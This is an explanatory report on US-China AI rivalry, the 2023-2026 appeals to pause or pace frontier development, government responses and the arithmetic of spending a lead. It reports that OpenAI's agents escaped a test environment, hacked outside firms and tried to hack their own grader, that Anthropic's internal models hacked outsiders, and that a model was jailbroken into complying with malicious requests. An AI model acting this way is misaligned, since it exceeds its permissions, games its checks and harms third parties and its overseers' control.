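# Rival national AI programmes: why calls for restraint are rejected, and what has stopped such races

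## What national AI programmes are and what it means to race

A national AI programme is a state's effort to have advanced artificial intelligence (AI) built under its jurisdiction, through its own laboratories, subsidies to firms, chips, power supply or procurement. Most of the leading work happens in the United States and China. Since 2023 scientists, campaigners and some company heads have asked for that work to slow down or stop, but both countries have continued it. Those asking for restraint fear that people will misuse AI systems or become unable to direct, correct or shut them down, which researchers call loss of control.

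### Who does the building

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Computers adjust the weights as they process huge amounts of text and other data, until the model can write software, answer chemistry questions or carry out tasks on a computer. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts.

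Private companies do nearly all of this. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models for 2025, of which industry alone made 87 and universities alone made one. The United States accounted for 50, China for 30 and South Korea for 5. OpenAI made the most (19), followed by Google (12) and the Chinese company Alibaba (11). The research group Epoch AI picks these models by hand, so the count indicates fairly well who is active but is a poor measure of who is ahead.

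Private spending is also far larger than public spending. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. (Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI, counted in operations or chips.) Stanford HAI puts the US government's AI contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion in total from 2013 to 2024. At its current rate, Anthropic spends that much in a little over six months.

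The atomic bomb was developed under a very different arrangement. In the 1940s the US government set the goal, funded the work, owned the main plants and was the only customer, and companies took part as its contractors. The term "national programme" described that arrangement exactly, but it fits AI more loosely because the state deals with firms that would be building AI anyway.

The state supplies some of the computing power that AI firms and public researchers use. By 2025 China had 85 AI supercomputers that were wholly or partly public, against 41 in North America, according to Stanford HAI. In November 2025 an American executive order launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy effort to speed up science with AI, which has drawn comparisons with the Manhattan Project. The state also protects its firms' position through export controls, which are legal limits on selling or renting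 chips, chipmaking tools or models to foreign buyers. It is a customer too, and its relations with suppliers are sometimes hostile. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

Governments could take more control of AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three ways the US government could create a single national project: nationalising the developers, starting its own project, or partnering with the companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a fully state-run project as very unlikely for reasons of cost, law and state capacity, and predicts a partnership in which the companies still make money.

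This looseness makes restraint harder in at least two ways. The US government could have ended the bomb project by cutting off its funding, but to halt frontier AI it would have to forbid companies to do something that customers and investors are eager to pay for. And a foreign government cannot easily tell whether the chips in a new American data centre will be used to answer customers' questions, train a stronger model or do military work, since the same building can do all three in one week.

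### What a state can grant or withhold

Chips are the easiest input for governments to control because so few companies make them. One firm, TSMC of Taiwan, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and the American designer Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, as Stanford HAI reports. Since October 2022 the United States has used this concentration to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the resulting American advantage in compute at nine to one.

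Chips need electricity, and governments decide how quickly a new data centre gets permits and a grid connection. AI data centres now have a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, about what New York state draws at its peak. Governments also decide which foreign researchers may come and work. The United States still has more AI talent than any other country, but Stanford HAI finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017. Visa rules are the obvious way for governments to influence this, though pay, politics and opportunities at home also affect where people move.

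Data is harder to withhold, since much of it is text from the public web that developers everywhere have already copied. Some governments try to keep other kinds of data within their borders. By the end of 2024, countries in East Asia and the Pacific had adopted 77 measures to do this, compared with 3 in North America.

The weights of a finished model are an input as well as a product, because anyone who obtains the file has the model without having paid to train it. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall such a model after its release. Nobody can recall a stolen model either, so a state can protect weights only until they are published or stolen.

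Training produces a model's weights. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), written from inside Anthropic, describes its two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, which follows, it learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Deployment means putting the finished model to use, which also requires chips. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, explains that Nvidia's H20, which the US government banned from export to China in April 2025, was valued for running trained models.

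A company may deploy its newest model internally long before the public sees it, using it for AI research that helps build its successor. Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in September that this was starting to happen across the industry (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

### Four requests that often pass for one

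Calls for restraint differ widely in what they would stop, and press coverage tends to blur the differences. In June 2026 Anthropic called for an international agreement to pause frontier development temporarily, or at least to slow it. SiliconANGLE covered this under the headline *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), which omits the option of slowing development.

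**Pacing** means slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve so that safety work can keep up. Amodei is explicit that it does not mean halting training or technical progress. One way to pace is to move compute from research to serving customers. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a company without pacing puts 66% of its compute into improving capabilities. With pacing, it puts in 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. A state that agreed to this would give up some speed, but its data centres would stay busy and its firms would keep earning. It would also have to let competing companies coordinate, which Amodei thinks is legally difficult without government support, and let outsiders check the result. It is not settled what those outsiders should measure. One candidate is pretraining loss, a score of how badly a model predicts text, but it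 leaves out gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan values it as a research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

**A pause on training** is a halt, for a set time or until developers meet certain conditions, to training models above some level. Individual companies have paused briefly. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes how some of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other firms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had to pause training after the incident. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its work on alignment, the effort to make models pursue the aims their developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's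 chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling six weeks "very substantial" among American companies that are rarely more than a few months apart.

During a national pause, a state would get no new models, although it could keep running existing ones. The pause would also shorten the state's lead, which is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. If the rival kept its pace, the lead would shrink by roughly a month for each month of pause.

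**A deployment delay** postpones the use of a finished model without restricting training. During the wait, the state gives up revenue and any public or military use, but it keeps the capability and could use the model in an emergency. For a government worried about rivals, this option requires the least sacrifice of the four. But it does little about accidents before release, and OpenAI's agents broke out during a test. A delay can also cover internal use. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors.

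**A permanent ban** would require a state to give up some kind of AI for good, along with any wealth, medicine or military strength it might have brought, and to rely on every other capable state doing the same indefinitely. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, released a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost all mental work. It gathered over 50,000 signatures. The text, reprinted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, would let the prohibition end once there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. It is therefore a conditional pause, though it is the statement most easily mistaken for a permanent ban. The conditions might take decades to meet, so a government deciding today could reasonably treat it as much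 the same as a ban.

### What makes it a race

Two countries are racing to build AI if each builds faster because it expects the other to build, not merely if both build quickly. A rough test is to ask what a government would do if it learned for certain that its rival had stopped. If it wants AI mainly for its hospitals and factories, it would continue at about the same speed, and a treaty with the rival would address only a small part of its reasons for building. Governments have mixed motives, which makes the test hard to apply from outside.

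Commercial competition resembles a race between states, and each intensifies the other. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes "each company—and country" as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A government can order all the companies under it to slow at once, so that none loses customers to a less careful competitor. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and has written on restraint in AI development, notes that no body can do this for states. A state that falls behind may also fear coercion or defeat, whereas a company loses customers and investors.

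It is also unclear what counts as being ahead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks on which capabilities a country is supposed to lead, by how much and for how long. In March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7% ahead on performance, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*, which suggests a narrow lead, while Parrack's nine-to-one estimate for compute suggests a comfortable one. An official in Washington could cite either figure, depending on the policy at issue.

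Races can start through what scholars of international relations call a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. The same thing can happen with heavy cars. A parent buys one to protect the children in a crash, which makes a crash more dangerous for the family next door, so they buy one too. Neither family wants to hurt anyone, but both have spent more and neither is safer than before.

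In the Cairo Review's 2025 essay, a critic of American policy argues that something similar is happening between Washington and Beijing. Washington restricted chip exports because it feared what China might do with advanced AI. China responded by restricting exports of critical minerals, while Huawei worked to rebuild the chip supply chain at home. The critic calls the resulting arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy. That diagnosis depends on both governments mainly wanting to be safe, because reassurance will not work if either wants to dominate the other.

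A government may accept that advanced AI could escape human control and still refuse to slow down, because it believes its rival will build the technology regardless. In that case, holding back alone leaves most of the danger in place and gives the rival whatever advantage the technology brings. If the government trusts its own engineers to be more careful, it may even conclude that the world is safer if they get there first. Carlsmith sets out this reasoning and adds that the same government could sensibly prefer to go slowly if it expected its rival to do the same. Amodei (2026), who heads an AI company, takes a similar position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He urges a slowdown but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

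Other governments may refuse restraint because they think the danger is exaggerated. The two kinds of refusal look alike from outside, but they call for different remedies. A serious accident or a convincing experiment might change the mind of a government that doubts the danger, while one that already believes in it needs evidence about what its rival will do.

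## What was asked from 2023 to 2026, and how governments answered

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the first widely noticed appeal, an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the risks of stronger ones.

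### Summits and statements, 2023 to early 2026

Governments were also worried, and they responded by asking for tests. In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House to have their models tested before release, partly by outsiders. In November Britain held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration saying that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm. They agreed to study the risks together but did not limit what anyone could build.

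The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closest to a promise to stop. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese firm Zhipu, said they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But the promise was voluntary, and each company would choose its own thresholds.

France hosted the third summit in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement in favour of inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the meeting that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the text was vague about global governance and had too little on national security. The statement did not include a request to slow AI development, so their refusals are weak evidence of how either government would answer one.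 India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. None of the four summits produced an agreement to slow frontier development.

The United Nations took a slower route. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI without prescribing policy. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body has power over AI developers. Even so, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that September that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. China's president, Xi Jinping, has urged the UN to take a leading role.

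American and Chinese officials also met directly, holding their first talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding covered only this use of AI and did not require either country to scale back AI development.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, but no major government took up the proposal. The institute's 2023 letter had specified what laboratories should stop and for how long. The new statement named no addressee and gave no date, which made it easier to sign but also easier for governments to leave unanswered.

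### The July letter

Anthropic called for an international pause or slowdown in June 2026, and a narrower request followed within weeks. In July OpenAI disclosed the break-out by its agents, whose targets included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Anthropic disclosed that its internal models had also hacked outsiders. On 28 July employees of the leading laboratories published their open letter to the US government.

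They asked for an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, not for a slowdown itself, and wrote that the world might need "the option to buy time". thezvi emphasised this distinction and expected opponents to ignore it. People who disagreed about much else supported this narrow request. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, while his colleague Leo Gao said coordinated slowing was necessary for survival.

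Published counts of the signatures range from 1,134 to over 1,300 because people kept signing. An early tally found 546 signatories from Anthropic (nearly 10% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 from Google (about 2%). They included senior people, among them Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies endorsed the letter, though OpenAI said pacing would be needed "at some point in the future". Hardly anyone from Musk's xAI signed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the wording was far too soft.

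The most quoted official response came six weeks later and concerned a different request. At a public event on 8 September, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published shortly afterwards by the Center for American Progress, a think tank, offers two readings of this. The hopeful one is that Bessent refused because he believed China would not pause, so a change in China's position could change his. The gloomier one is that the US would refuse whatever China did. Bessent's words fit both readings, and he did not say how he knew what China would do.

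### Five days in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September. He asked frontier companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to do whether or not others followed. He asked companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stood in the way. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this request included a waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei also asked the United States and its allies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

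Competitors quickly supported him. Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, and Musk agreed too. Altman also told *Fortune* that he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 over safety concerns. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, counts leaders at Google among the supporters. Some people who wanted stricter rules were less impressed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public, and asked whether the industry should be regulating itself at all.

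President Trump dismissed fears of human extinction on the Thursday before the essay appeared. On the Sunday after it, reporters at his golf resort in Ireland asked him about the slowdown. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins". He allowed that guardrails were possible, but said "negative forces" were bringing up dangers that would not happen. He therefore gave both of the usual reasons for refusing, that the rival will not wait and that the danger is exaggerated.

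The Speaker of the House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, mainly gave the first reason. He told CNN the same day that there should be no moratorium because China would overtake the United States (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He said that an emergency session of Congress to regulate AI would lose the race. He wanted the companies to lead in making AI safer.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. He wrote that they should stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission or that their motives were purely altruistic, since a damaging cyberattack by one of their products could expose them to huge lawsuits. This is a fair answer to a company that wants to slow down by itself, but it does not address Amodei's second request, because competitors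 who agree among themselves to slow down may well need permission.

China's foreign ministry replied at a regular press briefing on Monday 14 September. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and that all parties should promote its open and inclusive development. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presents this as a response to the company heads. In the quoted remarks, Guo was hostile to the appeal but did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did. Some later accounts make the reply more specific than it was. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, writes that the ministry accused the Americans of trying to preserve their technological supremacy, but Xinhua's report contains no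 such accusation.

The Chinese government acknowledged the dangers of AI that same weekend, when its minister of state security published an essay on six main risks, including one to the security of the regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Eric Xu of Huawei was blunter about pace, saying that Chinese laboratories could not yet perceive the risks that American ones reported and should build faster (Stan, 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*).

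The appeal that China rejected came from the heads of American companies, so headlines about "US calls" are misleading. The American president had turned it down a day before the Chinese foreign ministry did. Amodei had asked democratic governments to approach Beijing and had not addressed it directly. China was therefore commenting on an argument among Americans, and had no proposal from another government to accept or refuse.

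### What Washington and Beijing did agree

The two governments were preparing for talks throughout this exchange. Trump and Xi had met in Beijing in May, and Xi was due in Washington in late September. At a G20 finance meeting in North Carolina in late August, Bessent described an agenda that included keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. According to Reuters, the Americans also wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, and had raised the idea that both countries' laboratories should "police themselves" and share information.

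The state broadcaster CCTV set out China's conditions in a post that many observers took as a signal for the talks. It said the two sides should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and that the United States should first show that any rules would bind its own companies. CCTV also raised joint testing and possible regulation of capabilities that could do serious harm, which was a possible opening. The Center for American Progress urged the American delegation to ask outright whether China was open to pacing.

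The Center also listed five results that the September meetings could aim for, which makes a useful measure of what followed:

- a "red phone" for urgent AI safety concerns
- a shared definition of a genuine security threat
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
- a joint declaration that research on alignment and control should be public
- a joint statement by the two presidents on loss of control

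Xi's visit ran from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports two results: a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The channel resembles the first item on the Center's list. The dialogue meets about half of the third, since it had a date but no announced mandate to discuss pacing. The results included none of the other three items. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement and that American officials had announced the plan for an incident line before the leaders met.

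The two sides issued separate statements. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as a single page with few details. Trump said during the visit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. An incident channel suits a government with that view because it may help contain an accident or prevent a misunderstanding without slowing either side down.

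Something similar happened at home four days after Xi left, when several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. (The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI.) Amodei says the accord encouraged steps across the industry like the embedded evaluators he had proposed. The administration could thus adopt his plan's approach to inspection while rejecting its approach to speed.

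In New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, was supposed to advance this work. Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting.

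Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that, by his account, they had not gone into what the minimum was. On the same day he said that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Until someone defines these guardrails, nobody can tell whether either country has kept them, and neither has had to change anything it was doing.

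The other Shenzhen understanding has more content. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but its scope is unclear because Bessent described it in two ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him first on "any military decisions" and later on "major" military operations. A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Either wording lets both countries keep building more capable models, and Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

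Little seems to have come of the dialogue since. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises a *South China Morning Post* report that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. In early December the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The issues left for that meeting are mainly tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of a tariff truce. The G20's preparatory work on AI points away from new limits. At a ministerial meeting in North Carolina in early September, the United States introduced the "Carolina Principles", which would reserve new regulation for new problems. The Center for American Progress thinks loss of control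 could qualify as a new problem, but the principles contain no proposal to slow AI development.

### Whether anyone made an offer, and whether anyone stopped

As far as the public record shows, no government has formally offered another a mutual slowdown in frontier AI. The closest examples are the American idea that laboratories should police themselves, which was a proposal about cyberattacks, and the Chinese post about joint testing, which came from a broadcaster. Regulating a dangerous capability is also different from slowing all development. Someone may have made an offer in private, since the official accounts of the summits are so short. If nobody did, neither Beijing nor Washington has had to answer an offer with specific terms, and Bessent's claim that the Chinese will not pause remains a prediction. It could well be correct, given what Chinese officials and executives have said.

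No frontier programme is known to have stopped because of an appeal, either. Several companies have slowed down or paused for a time, but the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer were responses to accidents. Both companies largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards, and the Center for American Progress notes that neither company adopted a formal pause when it endorsed the idea of pacing.

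The US government has held models back as well. In June it used export controls to take Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks, and it later got OpenAI to agree to a limited release of GPT-5.6. Although the government says it cannot pause, it was willing to delay deployment even though this did some harm to its own leading firms. It did not stop them from training the next model. The same system exempted Chinese open-weight models, so in this respect Washington restrained its own companies more than their foreign rivals.

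Anthropic's delay to pretraining is the best candidate for a slowdown caused by an appeal. The company moved the start of its next model from November to January. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that no safety or security incident prompted the decision and that the aim was to meet a higher standard. The delay does not cover all of the company's research and development (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026). Altman wrote on the same day, 30 November, that OpenAI had also slowed its internal development, "at a real competitive cost".

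The men who slowed their companies were also the ones appealing for restraint, so the slowdowns can hardly be called answers to an appeal. They do count against the view that no competitor can ever risk losing time, since Anthropic gave up its six weeks without a promise from anyone else. No company has tried giving up six months on the same terms, so it is unknown whether one would.

### Hong Kong, 2 December

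The two essays of 30 November drew a response from China on 2 December, when senior Chinese specialists rejected the slowdown on a panel in Hong Kong, according to the *South China Morning Post*. The panel was part of a forum on AI cooperation and governance held by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore.

Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said "development is paramount" and China should not hold it back over one concern or another. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their original design or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said the pace of development should depend on evidence and market forces, and objected to letting powerful people with vested interests set it.

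These men advise the state but do not speak for it. The official coverage, a Chinese-language Xinhua report by 谢 (2026) titled *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*, describes university leaders and Hong Kong's justice secretary discussing cooperation, legal frameworks and the city's role as a bridge to the rest of the world, but does not mention the dispute over slowing down. The forum is therefore good evidence of what prominent Chinese advisers think, but weaker evidence of how Beijing would respond to an actual offer.

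The panel also took the danger more seriously than the headlines suggest. Its members agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement, the development that had alarmed Amodei. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who chaired the discussion, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set for it. Several speakers saw room for cooperation with the United States, particularly through the incident channel. Gong wanted the two governments to put the channel into practice, which he said would require them to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents each must report.

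## The view that the leader should slow down only as far as its lead allows

Amodei's two essays propose that American companies slow down together while they are still ahead, use the time to make their models safer, and speed up again before a Chinese project could overtake them. This would be a middle course between the pause that campaigners wanted and the full speed that both governments have chosen. Washington could start without Beijing's agreement. But the time gained cannot exceed the American lead, and estimates of that lead differ widely.

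### The case for pacing from the front

Two developments in 2026 persuaded Amodei that spending more on safety was no longer enough. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The agents went after targets nobody had assigned them and tried to hack the system that graded their work. They did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

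He thinks extra time would be useful now because current models can deceive, cheat and hack well enough for researchers to study those failures directly. If slowing down gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels, and they used it to work on alignment, he believes they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

The three things he asked for in September are steps in one plan, though they need not happen strictly in order. Embedded evaluators come first because they would let competitors believe each other's promises. That would make it easier for companies in democratic countries to coordinate, which is the second step. The companies need to slow down together because one that slows down alone mostly gives up its place. Anthropic had already made this point about a pause by a single laboratory: "It would change who the front-runner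 is" (quoted in Downes 2026, a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

The third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, would leave export controls in place. Douglas (2026) reports in *AI: Between Two Monsters* that, for Amodei, any such agreement must be either verifiable to a high standard or so narrow that cheating would not be catastrophic.

In his September essay, Amodei suggested slowing development by either limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities research or blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards. By his November essay he preferred thresholds, according to *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). A qualified agency would apply them, and the government could stop a training run as well as a release. Unlike a cap on compute, which slows careful and careless companies equally, a threshold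 lets a company move faster by making its models safer.

Amodei also wants a cautious company in front because it can interest its rivals in safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and he calls this a "race to the top". He concedes that it works to some extent from second place and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses both concessions in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and thinks that reaching them is too small a benefit to justify making everyone build faster.

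As Bauschard summarises the September essay, democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei gives two reasons. Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and even if they avoided an accident, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

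### Building a lead before spending it

In May, four months before the first essay, Anthropic published *2028* (2026), a policy paper that set out how large a lead over China it wanted the United States to have. The paper estimated that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. It argued that the United States and its allies could extend that lead to 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they closed gaps in the export controls and stopped Chinese laboratories from copying their models.

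The paper describes two futures. In one, Washington takes these steps, and China takes until 2029 or 2030 to match the American models released in 2028. Democracies then have time to settle the rules for AI. In the other, Washington does little and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts them to use faster in its economy and armed forces, which could outweigh the remaining American advantage.

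Anthropic argues on safety grounds that a close race makes companies release models before testing them properly and makes governments afraid to regulate. It also thinks talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed while the United States is far ahead. As evidence that Chinese laboratories are less careful, it reports that only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results as of the previous year. In an American government test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

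These figures are a good reason to worry about who leads, but they are weaker evidence that a longer lead would make the leader careful. OpenAI's agents broke out while American companies were ahead of China, and OpenAI's strongest commercial rivals were also American. A lead over China gives Washington room to slow those companies down, but the companies may not slow down unless someone makes them.

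The May paper and the September essay are more compatible than they seem, because the paper is about gaining a lead and the essay is about using it to slow down. The paper's lead of 12 to 24 months also matches the "year or two" that Amodei wants for alignment. But he proposed to start slowing down in 2026, before the United States had built a lead of that size.

### What a lead buys

Some simple arithmetic shows what the limit implies. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose two countries each gain one month's worth of capability per month, and the leader is L months ahead. The leader then slows to a fraction r of its former speed while the rival carries on as before. The gap shrinks by 1 − r each month, so the rival draws level after

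L / (1 − r) months.

A leader working at a fraction r of full speed gives up 1 − r months of progress every month, which adds up to its whole lead, L, by the time the rival catches up. If the leader is six months ahead and works at half speed, the rival catches up after 12 months. The leader has made six months of progress in that year, so the world reaches the next generation of AI six months later than it otherwise would have.

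The total delay is the same however much the leader slows down. A complete halt uses up a six-month lead in six months, and slowing to three-quarters speed makes it last for 24, but both delay development by six months. Slowing gently does give diplomats more time to reach an agreement before the lead is gone. A government that insists on staying two months ahead can use only four months of a six-month lead.

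Amodei's claim that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the United States' lead is therefore hard to accept as it stands. If only democracies take part, every month of delay shortens that lead by a month, unless something such as an agreement or a shortage of chips slows China too. This is why his third step combines diplomacy with export controls.

### How large the lead is

The most recent estimate of the lead, about three months, comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and the American model Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). The gap looks wider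 in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind.

On the three-month estimate, slowing down alone would gain three months, a quarter of the minimum Amodei wants. On the cybersecurity estimate, it would gain a little over half of that minimum. Anthropic delayed pretraining by six weeks. If every American company had stopped all development for that long, it would have used up almost half of a three-month lead. The actual delay used up far less because it covered only one stage of work at one company.

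Estimates of the lead also depend on when and how it is measured. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts in July thought Kimi K3 could narrow the gap to "weeks". When its successor, K3.1 Pro, appeared on 23 October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of the OpenAI and Google models in the comparison, which scored 53. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that no open-weight model had come so close to the frontier before. An official who looked at the ranking that day could have concluded that the lead was too small to allow much of a slowdown.

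Scores on a fixed set of tests can mislead over longer periods too. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using a single set to compare models of different ages, because every test reflects the time when it was made. Once most models do well on an old test, their similar scores can hide large differences in how well they handle newer tasks.

All these comparisons leave out models that their developers have not released. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April, so for a time the public ranking understated what an American company had. Chinese laboratories may also have stronger models than the public ones. Anthropic said in its May paper that they seem to be moving away from open release and keeping their best models to themselves. Comparing open Chinese models with closed American ones could therefore overstate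 or understate the American lead.

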